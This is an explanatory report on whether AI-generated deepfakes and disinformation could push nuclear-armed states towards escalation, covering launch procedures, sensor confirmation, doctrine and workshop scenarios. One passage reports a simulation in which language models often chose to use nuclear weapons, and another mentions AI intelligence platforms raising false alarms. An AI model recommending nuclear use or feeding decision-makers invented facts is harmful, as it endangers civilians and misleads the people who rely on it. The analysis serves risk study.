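# AI-generated information and the risk of nuclear escalation

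## How a nuclear launch decision is made and what information it uses

Nuclear escalation is the movement of a crisis or a conventional war towards the use of nuclear weapons. AI can now produce convincing false video, audio and text cheaply, and the question is whether such material could start a nuclear crisis or make one worse. There are two possible routes. The direct route is that someone in a chain of command mistakes false content for evidence of an attack, and a launch follows. The indirect route is that false content changes what leaders or the public believe, raises alert levels or adds to political pressure, making nuclear use more likely even if nobody takes the content as evidence of an attack.

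Synthetic media are images, audio, video or text that someone has made or altered with AI. The best-known kind is the deepfake, which imitates a real person's face or voice. Disinformation is false information that someone spreads to deceive. It can be made without AI, for example by putting a misleading caption on an old photograph, and much synthetic media deceives nobody. Analysts produce open-source intelligence from public material such as news, social media and commercial satellite images. Synthetic media and disinformation can both enter a government's own assessments through this work.

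How much AI-generated information affects the risk of nuclear escalation depends on how states decide to use nuclear weapons. The United States has published more about its procedures than any other nuclear power, so most of what outsiders know is about the American system.

### The American system and its purpose

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) comprises the people, procedures, sensors and communications a state uses to detect an attack, decide whether to use nuclear weapons and transmit orders. American NC3 consists of about 250 separate ground, air and space systems, according to an estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes its standard as "always/never", meaning that crews must always be able to carry out a president's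 order and no weapon may ever launch or detonate by accident or without that order.

Only the US president can order a nuclear launch. The Congressional Research Service's brief on launch authority explains that the president does not need the agreement of Congress or any general, and that neither can overrule the decision. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer, advises the president and joins the conference that authenticates an order, but is outside the chain of command for a launch. Officers must refuse an illegal order, though the Service expects doubts about legality to lead more often to consultation and a changed order than to refusal. Because the president decides alone, false information could affect the decision by misleading the president or the few people the president relies on for information.

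The designers of this system wanted the president to be able to respond to a massive Soviet surprise attack before the warheads landed. This option is called launch under attack, though many writers call it "launch on warning". Michael Hayden, a former director of the CIA, described the system as "designed for speed and decisiveness", with no provision for debate.

### From detection to launch

*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) gives a minute-by-minute timeline of the launch decision in a Russian missile attack. The timeline is an unofficial reconstruction by an expert who once served as a missile launch officer.

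| Minutes after Russian launch | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 | Infrared satellites detect the missiles' hot exhaust |
| 4 | Warning teams report their confidence that missiles threaten North America |
| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, officers notify the president and dial in advisers |
| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat and the options |
| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight |
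| 10–17 | The president hears updates and deliberates |
| 17–17.5 | The president gives an order and proves their identity |
| 18–20 | The Pentagon's command center transmits the launch order |
| 20–22 | Crews authenticate the order; missile crews also set targets and unlock the missiles |
| 22–27 | Land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to detonate |
| 35–40 | American submarines begin to fire |

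The first evidence of a launch is the heat of the rocket's plume. Satellites of the Space-Based Infrared System detect the plume of a large rocket as it climbs, and ground stations pass the data to North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint US-Canadian warning organisation in Colorado; Strategic Command in Nebraska, which is responsible for the nuclear forces; and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. The warning teams then have about three minutes to say whether their confidence in the threat is nil, medium or high.

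Accounts differ on how many people would examine the evidence of an attack before the president heard of it. For *All the King's Weapons*, Knight-Boyle (2025) interviewed Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, and Greg Weaver, a former nuclear planner on the Joint Staff. Kehler described a conference that begins with advisers trying to confirm the event from the warning data and whatever intelligence they have. More senior people then join, and the president comes in last. In a massive surprise attack, the officer in charge would probably bring the president in at once. Blair thought the president might first hear of an attack through a direct call from Strategic Command to his mobile phone, while Kehler and Weaver insist that a formal procedure would be followed.

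The head of Strategic Command briefs the president on the response options and their consequences, mainly how many civilians would die in Russia, and recommends a response. The options come from the "black book", a set of prepared strike plans in the satchel that a military aide carries wherever the president goes. Planners simplified it after Jimmy Carter complained that it was too dense to use in a hurry, and one former aide compared the new version to a breakfast menu. The president may ask for a different plan, if time allows, or may do nothing and wait for the missiles to land. Other senior advisers take part if they are reachable. Blair noted that in exercises and real events, some fail to join the call in time, and those who do only listen unless the president asks for their views.

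To give a launch order, the president reads out a code from a card called the "biscuit". The code proves the president's identity but does not itself launch anything. Even a very good imitation of the president's voice would therefore fail without the card. Staff at the command center turn a verified order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters, which contains the chosen plan, the launch time, and the codes that authenticate the order and unlock the weapons. Crews compare the authentication codes with those in their own safes. These checks are weaker against insiders' mistakes. Blair knew of an exercise in which Strategic Command retransmitted a practice launch order as a real one.

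Once the order is authenticated, little can prevent a launch. Five two-person crews control each squadron of fifty land-based missiles, and two crews can launch them by turning their keys, even if the other six officers refuse. Nobody can recall a missile after launch.

Missile flight time limits how long this process can take. Land-based missiles from Russia take around 30 minutes to reach the United States, and missiles from submarines near the coast might take half that, according to the Congressional Research Service. Some analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to take in the information, review the options and decide. Blair's sequence leaves about seven minutes between the end of the first briefing and the order. Ronald Reagan wrote in a memoir that he would have six minutes to decide, and wondered how anyone could apply reason to "a blip on a radar scope"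 in that time.

A fifteen-minute missile flight leaves the president even less time to decide. In Blair's timeline, the first silo missiles launch about five minutes after the president's order, and the salvo takes another five. If those steps took just as long, the president would have to decide by minute five to launch the whole salvo by minute fifteen. At minute five, officers might still be trying to reach the White House.

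### Two kinds of sensor

The main technical safeguard against a false warning is dual phenomenology, which means confirming an attack with two types of sensor that work on different physical principles. Infrared satellites detect heat, while radars detect radio waves reflected off a solid object. Sunlight might cause a false alarm in a satellite, and a software fault might cause one in a radar, but a single cause will rarely produce the same false alarm in both at once.

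The procedure around the sensors is less automatic than the phrase "verified sensor data" suggests. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of its nuclear handbook, divides attack assessment into four steps:

1. Surveillance: satellites and ground sensors detect events in the air and in space, and staff identify and report them.
2. Correlation: analysts combine the sensor data with intelligence on potentially hostile events.
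3. Warning: operators hold voice conferences with the sensor sites to check that the data are valid, and intelligence can corroborate them further.
4. Assessment: the commander of NORAD weighs the sensor information and judges how likely it is that an attack on North America is in progress.

No step allows a news report or a video to replace sensor data. But two of the four steps use intelligence, and the last is a judgement by a person who will have been following the crisis like everyone else.

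Confirmation from the second sensor, radar, also comes late. The American warning radars, in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and Britain, have a range of about 3,000 miles and can identify intercontinental missiles roughly ten minutes after launch, depending on where they were launched. In Blair's sequence, the first briefing is over by then. Dual phenomenology governs how the warning staff rate a threat but does not bind the president, who could order a launch on the satellite data alone instead of waiting for radar confirmation. Knight-Boyle thinks this is possible under such time pressure.

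Even when both sensors agree, they cannot distinguish a nuclear warhead from a conventional one on a missile that can carry either. Hypersonic glide vehicles change course after they separate from the rocket, so warning teams probably could not predict where they will land. Blair judged that stealthy cruise missiles launched from Russian submarines close to the American coast would probably escape detection for their whole flight, so the absence of a warning does not prove that there is no attack. Weaver told Knight-Boyle that confidence in a warning can be very high but that "there is almost no such thing as absolute certainty". Leaders resolve the remaining uncertainty using what they already believe about the other side.

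### Early warning and strategic warning

Those beliefs come largely from strategic warning, which is intelligence that an adversary may be preparing to attack. Analysts gather it over days or weeks. Early warning is a separate activity, in which satellites and radars detect a missile attack before the missiles land.

Early warning data goes from military sensors to military command centers. Strategic warning can draw on almost any information, including photographs of missile bases, intercepted messages, troop movements, agents' reports and speeches by the other side's leaders. Cortino and Murphy, following the Pentagon's definitions, list open sources alongside sensor data, commanders' assessments and classified intelligence as inputs to "situation monitoring", one of the five functions of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3).

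Shanahan, a retired American lieutenant general, warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that adversaries could fabricate crisis statements by political or military leaders, or use language models (the programs behind chatbots) to write tailored disinformation that manipulates the indicators used for strategic warning. This is a forecast, and Shanahan gives no example of it happening.

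When an alarm sounds, officers have to combine the two kinds of warning. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a certain pattern of sensor data is a thousand times more likely to appear if an attack is under way than if none is. On a calm day, when officers would put the chance of an attack at one in a million, the alarm raises it to about one in a thousand, and a malfunction is still by far the more likely explanation. In a bad crisis, when they might start from one in a thousand, the same data raise the chance to about one in two. False content could change that starting estimate without affecting any sensor. Officers don't do this calculation in practice, but Knight-Boyle describes a similar pattern in the real procedure. Officers are more likely to notify the president if other intelligence supports the warning, and especially if the country is already in a crisis.

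### Four decisions that use different information

At least four separate decisions can lead towards nuclear use, and they differ in how much time is available and what evidence they are based on.

**Raising alert levels.** The United States keeps its land-based missiles on alert every day and some of its submarines at sea, while its bombers and other nuclear forces stand at various stages of readiness, according to the Department of Defense's *Report on the Nuclear Employment Strategy of the United States* (2024). In a crisis, it can put more of them on alert. Leaders base that decision on strategic warning and political judgement, and they may have days to make it. Because they can reverse it, they will act on weaker evidence than they would want for a launch. However, the adversary's analysts watch for such movements and count them as strategic warning, so an alert prompted by a false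 report still gives them real movements to detect.

**Launch under attack.** The president would have only minutes to decide, using evidence from warning sensors. How far the United States relies on this option is in dispute. In its 2024 report, the Pentagon keeps the capability but says a credible response "does not depend on" it, and tells planners to keep reducing any pressure to launch while under attack. In *The Button*, quoted by Knight-Boyle, former defense secretary William Perry and Tom Collina argue that American policy still pushes the president towards launching, because missiles left in their silos would be lost. Defenders of the policy, according to the Congressional Research Service, answer that a president can always wait and, in present conditions, would be unlikely to read an ambiguous warning as an all-out attack. That is convincing in ordinary times, but less so in a crisis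 when the president already expects the worst.

**Retaliation after impact.** A president who waits until after impact has much better evidence, since the American warning system includes sensors that detect nuclear explosions. The president could still retaliate, because submarines at sea would probably survive. In Blair's timeline, they fire only after the first Russian warheads have landed, even when the president has ordered a launch under attack. By this stage, false content can hardly create a belief that an attack has happened, but it could still cause confusion about who was responsible or whether more strikes are coming. The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a research organisation that works for the Pentagon, lists re-establishing deterrence after an adversary's nuclear strike among the circumstances in which the United States might want to use nuclear weapons promptly. The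 time pressure across the circumstances it lists ranges from minutes to days.

**First use** means using nuclear weapons before an adversary has used them. The United States has never ruled it out. There may be no missile in the air for sensors to detect, so the decision depends on intelligence, the course of a conventional war and a reading of the enemy's intentions. Kehler thought it would most plausibly arise in a crisis or a regional conflict with a nuclear adversary, perhaps one that had escalated further than anyone expected. Officers who received such an order would have time to ask what was happening and why nuclear weapons were being considered, and Kehler regarded those questions as a real check. They are a good defence against a president who acts on a whim, but would be less effective against a false belief that the president and the officers share.

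IDA's list also includes strikes to limit an adversary's nuclear forces before it can use them. This form of first use depends almost entirely on strategic warning, because a president who ordered it before any nuclear attack would need to believe that one was coming. American policy on such strikes may be shifting. The Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, wanted to de-emphasise the long-standing requirement for "damage limitation", which involves a massive strike on a nuclear adversary. Liang's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026) reports that the review Colby leads will also recommend more limited nuclear options. These would give a president more choices in slow, ambiguous situations, where early warning is least useful.

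### Other nuclear-armed states

Outsiders know much less about procedures in other nuclear-armed states, and governments publish doctrine to send a message to adversaries as well as to instruct officers. Britain and France rely mainly on submarines that could survive a first strike, so they have little reason to launch on warning. Israel does not confirm that it has nuclear weapons.

Russia comes closest to the American pattern. Its current doctrine dates from November 2024, and the official English text is the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024). The Arms Control Association's *Russia Revises Nuclear Use Doctrine* gives one of the conditions for nuclear use as "reliable information on the launch of ballistic missiles" against Russia or its allies. The 2024 text added another, which the Belfer Center at Harvard describes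 as reliable data on a massive launch of aircraft, cruise missiles, drones or hypersonic vehicles that cross the Russian border. Both conditions call for reliable information, but the evidence would differ. Infrared satellites can detect a ballistic missile launch anywhere in their view, whereas detecting a swarm of low-flying drones depends on air-defence radars and observers on the ground, and somebody has to decide when a raid becomes "massive".

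Russia's sensor coverage is also thinner than America's. *Early warning*, a page on the analyst Pavel Podvig's independent website Russian strategic nuclear forces, lists four warning satellites that may have been operational in January 2026. Four should be enough for continuous coverage of possible launch areas, but reliable detection would probably take ten. Even a specialist can be unsure of the satellites' condition. In post titles listed in the site's *Blog archive*, Podvig described them as "not in good shape" on 28 December 2025 and wrote four days later that they "may not be dead yet". If they failed, Russia would have to rely on ground radars, which detect missiles later in flight, and would lose both warning time and the second kind of evidence that satellites provide.

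China has long pledged not to use nuclear weapons first, and for decades it planned to absorb an attack before retaliating, which requires little instant warning. IntelliNews, citing the Arms Control Association, reports that China is now developing faster early-warning, command and response systems, and that outside analysts think these could support launch on warning for its silo missiles. In that case, the pledge would not protect against error, because a launch on a false alarm would be first use even if China meant it as retaliation. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* cites China's "Chairman Responsibility System" as an example of a command structure that reserves launch decisions for the leader.

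India and Pakistan would have very little time to decide, because they share a border and a ballistic missile travelling a few hundred kilometres lands within roughly five to ten minutes. In Blair's American timeline, the president might only just have heard of the attack by then. Neither country has disclosed a satellite warning network like the American one. India says it will not use nuclear weapons first, with exceptions, and Pakistan has declined to make that promise. A considered launch under attack is barely feasible for either country, so the most important decisions concern alert levels and first use, and these depend on strategic warning and the political mood. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports the judgement of American intelligence agencies that year that relations between the two "remain a risk for nuclear conflict".

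The two neighbours do at least notify each other of ballistic missile launches. A notification identifies a rocket as a test, which no sensor can do. Russia has reiterated its commitment to a similar arrangement with the United States. China has no regular arrangement with the United States, and reportedly gave it little advance notice of a submarine missile test on 6 July 2026. An American proposal for notification among all five long-established nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) had not won consensus by May 2026.

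North Korea has the lowest written threshold for nuclear use. A law of September 2022 permits it if the leadership judges that an attack with nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction has begun or is near. The law also permits it if the leadership judges that an attack on itself or on the nuclear command has begun or is near, even one with conventional weapons. If an attack endangers the command system, the law provides for an automatic nuclear strike under a pre-set plan. North Korea has no known satellites that can detect a missile launch. Its leaders would have to judge whether an attack is near from their own reading of American and South Korean force movements and of intercepted or public statements.

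## The argument that social media cannot trigger a launch

A common reply to fears about deepfakes and nuclear war is that armed forces act on verified sensor data and ignore what people post online. In full, the reply has four premises:

1. Launch under attack requires warning sensors to detect and confirm an attack.
2. Public posts are not an input to that confirmation.
3. Launch orders travel only through authenticated channels, so a fake order would fail.
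4. People check the evidence, and a person decides whether to launch.

Therefore, a fabricated post cannot cause a launch.

The argument concerns whether social media can trigger a launch directly, and on that question it is strong. A fabricated video of missiles leaving their silos produces no heat for a satellite to detect and no echo for a radar. A cloned recording of the president's voice does not supply the codes needed to order a launch. For a post alone to cause a launch, the warning staff, the advisers and the president would all have to ignore that no sensor had detected anything.

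### Who makes the argument

The argument circulates mainly as an informal reply and seems to have no standard published statement. The closest is an assumption in Technology for Global Security's *Social Media Storms and Nuclear Early Warning Systems* (2019), which reports on an October 2018 workshop held with the Nautilus Institute and Stanford University. The organisers assumed that social media only ever has influence "at the margin", as a supplement to intelligence and sensor data, and that no nuclear commander would make a decision "solely based on social media posts". They adopted this working hypothesis to simplify the discussion and warned that it "may not be sound". The assumption is weaker than the four-premise argument because "solely" allows that a post could add to other evidence.

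Former officials have defended parts of the case. In ChinaTalk's interview *Nukes and AI*, Pranay Vaddi, once the senior director for arms control on the US National Security Council, said that a stronger safety culture has made the false alarms and accidents of the Cold War much harder to repeat, though not impossible. The improvements he described were mostly in the weapons themselves, such as less sensitive explosives, fewer liquid-fuelled missiles and better controls against unauthorised use. These are good evidence that a warhead will not explode by accident, but they have little bearing on how a warning team would treat an ambiguous signal.

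Research on social media in real crises offers some support for this argument. *Mean Tweets*, the notice for a talk at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, gives one project's early findings that social media was less escalatory than the press and think tanks often suggested, that most tweets were "cheap talk", and that people typically interpreted messages through narratives they already held. The National Defense University, which advertised the same talk, traces the work to King's College London, where researchers had run a "Twitter wargame". Part of the inspiration was a novel by Jeffrey Lewis in which North Korea's leaders misread a tweet by Donald Trump, leading to nuclear war.

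Williams and Drew (2020) were more worried in the project's final report, *Escalation by Tweet*. They concluded that social media could exacerbate tensions during a crisis, and advised officials to stop tweeting when one began. In a foreword, the strategist Lawrence Freedman was somewhat reassured by signs that disinformation is not simple to spread, since it may need an established narrative to be credible. The study concentrated on what governments and officials posted on Twitter between mid-2018 and early 2020. These messages came from known accounts, at a time when convincing synthetic media was still hard to make, so the study is weak evidence about large numbers of anonymous fakes.

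In a 2025 report, researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, found no plausible way for AI to cause human extinction through nuclear war, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). This finding does not show that social media cannot trigger a launch, because extinction would require far more than a single launch. The same researchers considered two kinds of disinformation that might lead to nuclear use. "Soft" disinformation consists of messages that persuade leaders a strike is necessary, while "hard" disinformation consists of manipulated technical data or signals. The argument about social media does not address the hard kind, because an intruder could alter the data inside a warning system without posting anything.

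### Singer's essay on AI and launch decisions

In his June 2026 AI Frontiers essay, *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, Peter W. Singer argues that no government is likely to let AI decide on a launch. Singer is a strategist at the think tank New America, not the philosopher Peter Singer. The first half of his title refers to delegating the launch decision to AI, though it could easily be mistaken for a claim that social media cannot trigger a launch.

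Some of the reasons are technical. An AI system trusted with the decision would have to withstand an adversary's attempts to manipulate its inputs, which has proved very hard. There is also no data from past nuclear wars to train it on. Singer gives more weight to the political reasons. Leaders would not defer to a machine on a Supreme Court nomination, let alone a nuclear war, and authoritarian leaders are even less inclined to give up such a decision.

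Singer adds that armed forces have little use for AI in this role. They want it to find and hit moving targets, as in the 2026 war between the United States and Iran, when American forces struck more than 10,000 targets in four weeks. Nuclear targets are mostly large, and planners usually choose them in advance. Singer also cites a study of over 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from China's military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. The essay is partly a reply to the attention given to simulations such as one at King's College London, in which language models often chose to use nuclear weapons.

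None of this implies that false information is harmless, and Singer doesn't claim that it is. The second half of the title refers to three ways in which AI could already be making it more likely that people will choose war:

- **Arms racing.** Governments believe that whoever leads in AI will dominate, and that a country which falls behind may never catch up. Each advance by a rival then looks like a potential catastrophe.
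- **Misperception.** Singer writes that deepfakes have already misled heads of state, including leaders of nuclear powers, and that American and Pakistani leaders have reacted to AI-generated images and spread them online. Leaders may also misjudge the balance of power, because AI capabilities are much harder to count than ships or missiles.
- **Faster weapons.** Hypersonic gliders can manoeuvre around sensors and get closer before anyone detects them. Singer estimates that this could cut the time for a decision from 15–30 minutes to less than ten.

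Misperception and faster weapons both weaken the argument that social media cannot trigger a launch. A president who had believed a fake the day before would enter a launch briefing with a different view of the adversary. Faster weapons would shorten the warning, leaving less time for a second sensor to correct a mistake. Singer notes that leaders under time pressure tend to fix on the first ideas they hear. In the Cuban missile crisis, many of the most dangerous options came up in the frantic early days, but leaders had time to reject them.

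Singer's case is less convincing on AI advice than on delegation to AI. Singer thinks leaders would not blindly follow an AI's recommendation against their own judgement. A reader who replied to the essay in AI Frontiers agrees, but doubts that a leader would refuse to consult an extremely capable AI that answers almost instantly, "even as one advisor among many". If that AI drew on public sources, false content could reach a president who never looked at social media.

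### How well the premises hold

The premise about authenticated orders is the strongest. The Institute for Security and Technology's *NC3 Primer on Strategic Warning Decision Support and Adaptive Targeting Subsystems* (2025) lists authentication and secure two-way communication among the main functions of the American system. But authentication only establishes who gave an order, so a launch order that a president gives because of a false belief would still pass authentication.

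Sensor confirmation is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because an American president does not have to wait for it and it can take too long. Technology for Global Security's report points out that if satellites and radars raise separate alarms, staff may have to resolve them in sequence and might run out of time before they can check one against the other.

Some nuclear-armed states have no such sensors. The organisers gave North Korea as an example. Its officials have access to social media, so their first warning of approaching missiles or bombers might come from Twitter or Facebook. If the report were false, they would have no satellite or long-range radar data to check it against.

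Public posts are not an input to the formal American launch procedure, but in practice the separation is less complete. According to the workshop report, Strategic Command streamed Twitter feeds onto the monitors of its "battle deck", beside images of missile trajectories. The organisers did not know what role the feeds played in assessing threats. They thought that relying almost entirely on classified systems in a crisis had once given commanders some protection from false information, but doubted that this protection would last when a president announced policy on Twitter.

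They were most concerned about posts that arrive when something else has already gone wrong. A statement from a head of state, apparent eyewitness footage of a launch, or a spreading rumour of an attack could tip an assessment from "no attack underway" to "possible attack" if a faulty sensor reading also suggested an attack. This would still be the direct route, but the post would be only one of several causes.

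In a March 2026 article excerpted by the Genetic Literacy Project (2026), security researcher Herbert Lin writes that synthetic content already shapes early assessments and crisis briefings, "often with more impact than traditional intelligence". If this were true of nuclear warning, the argument's premise would be false. Outsiders cannot easily test Lin's claim, because governments rarely publish what their leaders hear in a crisis. The published evidence supports the more modest claim that some of the people who assess threats can see social media posts.

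A government could try to keep all public material from those people, but it would lose useful information. Williams and Drew recommend that American officials use social media to learn about potential adversaries, and genuine footage of missiles on the move is valuable intelligence. The workshop participants left open whether early warning systems should include social media reports.

The last premise, that people check the evidence and decide, matches American policy. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which Vaddi quotes, commits the United States to keeping a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. But this has an obvious weakness as a defence against disinformation, because disinformation works by deceiving people. A fake video cannot change an infrared satellite's data, but it might mislead the officer who interprets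 the data. Trinkunas, writing in *Three Tweets to Midnight*, warns that information overload may make it harder for leaders to tell true reports from false ones, especially when their own sources and their political supporters send them information at the same time. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, likewise argue that AI can overwhelm decision-makers with information in a crisis and amplify their existing blind spots.

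These reasons to expect mistakes don't show that a human check is worse than none. People can notice that an alarm makes no sense, which a simple detector cannot. How much they help depends on what they believe before the alarm sounds.

### A worked example with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule describes how a belief should change in response to new evidence. It is simplest to use with odds. Odds of 1 to 1,000 on an attack mean one chance that an attack is under way for every thousand chances that none is, which is a probability of about 0.1%. The rule is:

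*odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio*

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if there is an attack, divided by the probability of seeing it if there is none.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the odds of an attack on a calm day are 1 to 1,000,000 and that each of two sensors is right 999 times in 1,000, whether or not an attack is under way. An alarm from one sensor then multiplies the odds by about 1,000 (0.999 divided by 0.001), and a sensor that detects nothing divides them by about 1,000. If the sensors' errors are independent, officers can apply one ratio after the other.

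| Situation | Starting odds | Probability before any sensor report | After one alarm | After two alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm day | 1 to 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 50% |
| Calm day with a viral fake | 2 to 1,000,000 | 0.0002% | 0.2% | 67% |
| Crisis full of false reports | 1 to 10,000 | 0.01% | 9% | 99% |

On the calm day, a viral fake that doubles the odds of an attack raises the probability only from one in a million to two in a million, unless a sensor also raises an alarm. Sensors can also counter a much more persuasive fake. If a video convinced officers that an attack was as likely as not, and both sensors then detected nothing, the odds would fall back to 1 to 1,000,000. The calculation therefore supports the sceptics' central point, provided that the sensors could have detected the attack. If officers feared stealthy cruise missiles, the lack of an alarm would reassure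 them much less.

False reports make a crisis more dangerous because they change how a later alarm is interpreted. If the reports raise the starting odds of an attack to 1 to 10,000, a single false alarm brings the probability to 9%, about ninety times as high as on the calm day, even though the sensors are just as reliable. A second sensor that detects nothing would cancel the alarm and return the odds to 1 to 10,000. But the radars report late, so the president would have to start weighing the options while the probability was still 9%.

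That higher starting estimate could be partly accurate. If the adversary's leaders believe the same false reports, they may have become more likely to attack. An officer who reasons perfectly would then be right to take an alarm more seriously.

False content can also do harm if officers count it as evidence in its own right. Suppose they see a video of missiles rising from a forest and judge it 100 times more likely to appear during an attack than otherwise. On a calm day with one false alarm, the video would raise the probability of an attack from 0.1% to 9%. But that likelihood ratio is far too high. Anyone can make such a video in minutes, so it is almost as likely to appear when there is no attack, and the ratio should be close to 1. Officers who understand this will discount the fake, but they will also have to discount genuine footage.

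The assumption that sensors fail independently is doubtful, because data from satellites and radars can pass through the same computers and communication links. The workshop organisers noted that chips and communications hardware in shared systems had failed in the past, causing the cross-check between sensors to fail too. Suppose that one false alarm in ten comes from a shared fault that affects both sensors. If the first sensor gives a false alarm, the chance that the second will do the same is about one in ten instead of one in a thousand, so a second alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by only about 10. Two alarms would mean a 1% chance of an attack on a calm day and a 50% chance in the crisis. Officers who wrongly assumed independence would put these figures at 50% and 99%.

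Officers also have to estimate how reliable each alarm is, and they can do this well or badly. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) describes how Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, doubted a 1983 alarm that reported five American missiles. Petrov thought a real attack was very unlikely to consist of only five missiles, and he knew the warning system was new and relatively untested. Both considerations lower the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule, because an attack would rarely produce a report of only five missiles and an untested system is more likely to raise a false alarm.

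### Decisions the argument does not cover

Where warning systems are good, a post alone is very unlikely to lead directly to a launch under attack. Even if a sensor fault occurred at the same time, the false warning would still have to pass a check against the other sensor. The argument is much weaker for countries with few sensors, or when warning time is so short that a leader must decide on the first report.

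The argument also applies only to launch under attack, not to first use, which does not require a warning of incoming missiles. If a president is considering a nuclear strike because a conventional war is going badly or because an enemy seems about to attack, the warning sensors will show no missiles whether or not the president's fears are justified. The absence of a warning has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so it cannot correct a false belief about the enemy.

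The argument also leaves out alert levels. In the example, a flood of false reports raises the probability of an attack from one in a million to one in 10,000. No sensible leader would launch at either probability, but a hundredfold increase might well persuade one to disperse bombers or send more submarines to sea.

The example assumes clear signals of known reliability, but a real signal may be faint or partial. Suppose a faint signal is only ten times more likely to appear during an attack than at other times. In the crisis, it should raise the probability of an attack to about 0.1%. An officer who has spent a week reading false reports that war is imminent might mistake the same signal for a clear alarm and put the probability at 9%. The reports would then have affected the officer's judgement twice, by raising the starting odds and by changing how the officer interpreted the signal.

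## Proposed routes from false information to nuclear use

In most proposed routes from false information to nuclear use, someone comes to believe something false, such as that missiles are on their way, that an adversary is about to attack, or that the wrong country was responsible for an attack. The type of mistake determines what could correct it. Sensors can show that no missiles are in the air, but they cannot detect what an adversary intends.

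The RAND researchers distinguish "hard" from "soft" disinformation, which roughly matches the division between direct and indirect routes. Hard disinformation, meaning falsified technical data, belongs to the direct route. Soft disinformation mostly works indirectly, by making a leader more willing to use nuclear weapons first or to believe a later alarm.

### False evidence of an attack

If an intruder falsified the data inside a warning system, even careful operators could believe it, because it would look like any other reading from their own instruments. The main check is a second sensor, because the intruder would have to produce matching false readings on both, and those readings would also have to look like a plausible attack to the people reviewing them. This check would be weaker if the two sensors shared computers, as it is for accidental faults.

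In *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*, Johnson (2021) judged that less sophisticated non-state groups probably could not carry out a cyberattack on early-warning satellites and radars, but expected AI to make such an attack easier for them.

In *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* (Foreign Affairs, 2025), Erin Dumbacher suggests that a deepfake could convince the leader of a nuclear-armed state that an adversary's first strike was under way. Dumbacher also warns that an intelligence platform that uses AI could raise a false alarm about a mobilisation or a "dirty bomb", a device that scatters radioactive material. The article's main recommendation is that humans keep control of early warning until engineers can prevent AI systems from inventing facts or responding to deceptive inputs.

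Human control would help against the platform's false alarm, because an officer could ask what evidence supported it. It would help less against a deepfake that reaches a leader's phone, since the warning staff might never see the video. In that case, the leader could check by asking the staff whether any sensor has detected a launch.

Political leaders who follow social media outside the official system could misinterpret or overrule a warning system that is working properly, according to the workshop report from Technology for Global Security. A leader would need some reason to distrust the sensors, and a technical failure could provide one. The organisers pointed out that sudden silence from a sensor can itself suggest an attack, because an enemy might have disabled it. A fake that coincided with an outage would therefore be harder to dismiss than the same fake while every sensor was working.

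### False beliefs about an adversary's intentions

Soft disinformation does not have to get past any sensors. A leader might hear a fabricated recording of enemy generals discussing a strike planned for the next day, and no satellite could show that the conversation never took place. Intelligence officers could trace where the recording came from and compare it with intercepted messages and troop movements. They could also contact the other government, but its denial would be weak evidence, because a government planning an attack would deny it too.

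Herbert Lin examines how AI could contribute to mistakes of this kind in an article of March 2026, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *AI in the information ecosystem and its impact on nuclear escalation*. Lin's three hypothetical scenarios concern Taiwan, a confrontation between the United States and North Korea, and a NATO exercise. Drollette (2026), in *Disinformation as a multiplier of existential threat*, describes three effects that AI has in them, each of which involves a different mistake:

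- **Shaping perceptions.** Leaders misjudge what the adversary wants. Advisers who know the adversary well, or direct talks, might correct them.
- **Contaminating intelligence.** An analyst accepts a fabricated item as a genuine report. Comparing it with sources that the forger cannot reach could expose it.
- **Destabilising signals.** Nuclear-armed states use statements and military movements to indicate their intentions to one another. A government might mistake a fake signal for a real one, or the reverse. An authenticated channel between the two governments could settle which it is.

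A military exercise suits this kind of deception because real forces are already moving. A forger only has to misrepresent their purpose, and satellite images would then seem to support the lie. Announcing the exercise in advance is a better defence than denying the lie afterwards, because nobody can dismiss the earlier announcement as a response to the accusation.

The 2018 workshop explored similar crises in more detail. The organisers gave small groups of participants a conflict scenario set in 2021. Each group made the scenario more plausible, then devised a "circuit breaker", a step that would interrupt the escalation towards nuclear war.

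| Crisis | Misleading or unproven claims | Dangerous belief | Proposed circuit breaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and North Korea | Early reports blame North Korea for an airliner that South Korean marines shot down by mistake. Millions of accounts repeat an order for American and allied civilians to leave Korea. | North Korea attacked first, or the United States is about to | A joint fact-finding mission and press conferences, and civilians who carry aid into North Korea |
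| India and Pakistan | Militants claim to hold stolen Pakistani warheads. Posts link a reported plot against India's prime minister to a controller in Kashmir. | Pakistan's government is behind the attacks | Social media companies slow traffic and give priority to vetted accounts, while governments talk privately |
| NATO and Russia | Islamic State spreads rumours that Russia will invade the Baltic states and that American forces will attack Kaliningrad, a Russian territory on the Baltic. | The other side is about to strike | An international body that sends the same sensor data to all the nuclear powers |
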